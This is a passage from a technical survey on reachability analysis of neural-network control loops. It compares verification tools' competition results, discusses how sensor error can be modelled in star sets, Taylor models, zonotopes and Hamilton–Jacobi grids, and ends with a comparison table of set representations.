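No tool solved the docking problem as stated, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, but JuliaReach proved it for half the range of starting velocities. CORA solved the cart-pole problem for a starting set 40% as wide in each coordinate as the one specified. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so the analysis must pass through the network 500 times. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suspect that this high frequency causes the difficulty, as it did for the taxiing aircraft. An anytime loop would face the same problem whenever its controller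 uses short update times.

### Why the times are not strictly comparable

All five tools ran on the same server, but they differ in programming language and in how much they do in parallel. JuliaReach analysed its 240 boxes one after another, while CROWN-Reach analysed the 1,024 parts of the drone's starting set in parallel. The developers also tuned their settings for each problem, and the times don't include that tuning.

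Tools can also do different kinds of work to reach a "settled" result. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one violates the requirement, confirms the violation with a reachability computation, because rounding errors in the simulation could produce a false alarm. NNV proved the airplane unsafe by computing reachable sets from a smaller starting region, while JuliaReach started from a single corner of the starting set.

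The immrax times are for a different problem, since the tool treats the controller as acting continuously. It took 0.07 s for cruise control and about 0.02 s for each of two oscillating-cart cases. For attitude control, the report lists immrax's result as a violation in one place and as a proof in another.

Comparing results across papers is even harder. The forward analysis in the FaBRIC experiments took 1,158 s for a unicycle with a medium-sized network, while the competition tools took 8 to 16 s for their unicycles. Both cover 10 s of driving in 50 steps, but the networks and computers differ, one plant is discrete and the other continuous, and the FaBRIC experiments prove an extra property. Akinwande and colleagues report that their mixed-integer method outperformed CORA on their own set of discrete-time problems.

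### Where sensor error enters

None of the 12 competition problems has sensor error. The networks receive the exact state at fixed intervals, and the only continuous disturbance is a tiny ±0.0001 in the unicycle's acceleration. Xie and Alanwar's model has no noise term either.

DiffReach models sensing errors as uncertainty about the starting state, which covers one bad reading but not a new error at every step. For the plant x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x̂, an initial uncertainty of ±0.1 shrinks to about ±0.0001 after ten steps. If every reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the uncertainty stays at ±0.1.

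FaBRIC adds its disturbance to the command, so it can include sensor error indirectly. The earlier toy controller changes its acceleration by at most 1 m/s² per metre of distance error and 1 m/s² per m/s of speed error. If the readings can be off by 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, a disturbance of ±1 m/s² covers the effect. This is sound but overestimates the effect when the toy neuron is off, because the error then has no effect. Adding a variable e to the mixed-integer program and feeding x + e to the network would avoid this overestimate.

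Methods based on linear bounds can include the error with a short calculation. Suppose the command satisfies

W₁x̂ + b₁ ≤ u ≤ W₂x̂ + b₂

for every reading in the box of possible readings. Substituting x̂ = x + e, with every entry of e at most ε in size, lowers the left side by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in each row of W₁. The right side rises by the corresponding amount for W₂. The next state is then linear in x plus a known margin, so a linear program can bound it for a linear plant. The error costs precision twice, because the bounds must also hold over a larger box of readings and are therefore looser.

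*Hamilton–Jacobi analysis* divides the state space into a fixed grid and computes a value for each grid point, as Akinwande and colleagues explain in the FaBRIC paper. In a discrete-time version, the value can be the smallest distance to the unsafe set W that the loop might have over the remaining steps, counted as negative inside W. The computation assumes the worst reading that the sensor error allows at every step. The method handles any plant and any controller, and it works backwards in time by design. But a grid with 100 points per coordinate has 10,000 points for the braking car and 10²⁴ for a drone with 12 state variables. Values between grid points are also only approximate unless the analysis bounds the interpolation error.

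### Errors that depend on the sensing time

Gupta and colleagues' algorithms analyse an error that depends on the sensing time. None of the works discussed in this section does, but their set representations differ in how well they could handle such an error.

For the Hamilton–Jacobi grid, the sensing time becomes one more coordinate. Let s(x) be the signed distance from x to W, and let V₀(x, τ) = s(x). Then

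Vₖ(x, τ) = min{s(x), min Vₖ₋₁(F(x, u′, τ′), τ′)},

where the inner minimum covers every reading x̂ within P(τ) of x, and (u′, τ′) = G(x̂). The loop is safe for k steps if Vₖ is positive at every starting state and update time. P can have any shape, and the braking car's grid grows to a million points.

Among the cars between 40 and 60 m, the nearest have the largest error bound, 0.25 m. A box or an ordinary zonotope can't let the range of one variable depend on another, so it must allow that error for every car. DiffReach's linear Taylor models have the same limit. A star set can store the linear bound on the error e derived earlier. A polynomial zonotope can multiply instead, with a new variable β between −1 and 1:

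e = β(0.2 − 0.04α₁ + 0.008α₁²), plus a remainder of at most 0.002.

For a car in the middle of the range, this allows an error of 0.202 m, while the star set allows 0.208 m and the true bound is 0.2 m. The advantage grows when the update times vary more, because the straight line then fits c/τ badly.

Polynomials fit the jumps in a step function poorly. Hybrid zonotopes and mixed-integer programs can represent the function exactly by using binary variables to select the step. A star set has to either enclose all the steps within linear bounds or split at each jump.

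The table compares the representations on these points. The sensor-error column shows what each format could store, whether or not a tool does so yet. The counts refer to the 15 competition cases above.

| Representation | Exact operations | Growth per step | Nonlinear plants | Sensor error | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star sets (NNV) | affine maps, cuts, ReLUs by splitting | variables and constraints for errors and unstable neurons | linear part and box, or conversion to zonotopes | bound can vary linearly with the state | 7 of 15 cases |
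| Taylor models (JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach) | affine maps | more terms, up to a chosen degree | polynomial in state and time, plus remainder | bound can vary as a polynomial | CROWN-Reach, 13 of 15 cases |
| Polynomial zonotopes (CORA) | affine maps, sums, products | more terms until reduction | exact for polynomial maps, otherwise remainder | bound can vary as a polynomial | 12 of 15 cases, drone in 30 s |
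| Intervals with mixed monotonicity (immrax) | few | none | bounds on rates of change | largest error for every state | cruise control in 0.07 s, continuous controller |
| Hybrid zonotopes | affine maps, cuts, unions, ReLUs | continuous and binary variables | straight pieces, as many as needed | step functions exact | forward and backward sets for recurrent networks |
| Linear Taylor models with CROWN (DiffReach) | affine maps | none | linear part plus remainder | largest error for every state | 72 state variables, 100 steps in 0.2 s |
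| Mixed-integer enclosures (FaBRIC) | ReLU networks | none with a box after each step, otherwise one copy of the loop | straight pieces, as many as needed | step functions exact | unicycle, 50 steps, both properties in 521 s |
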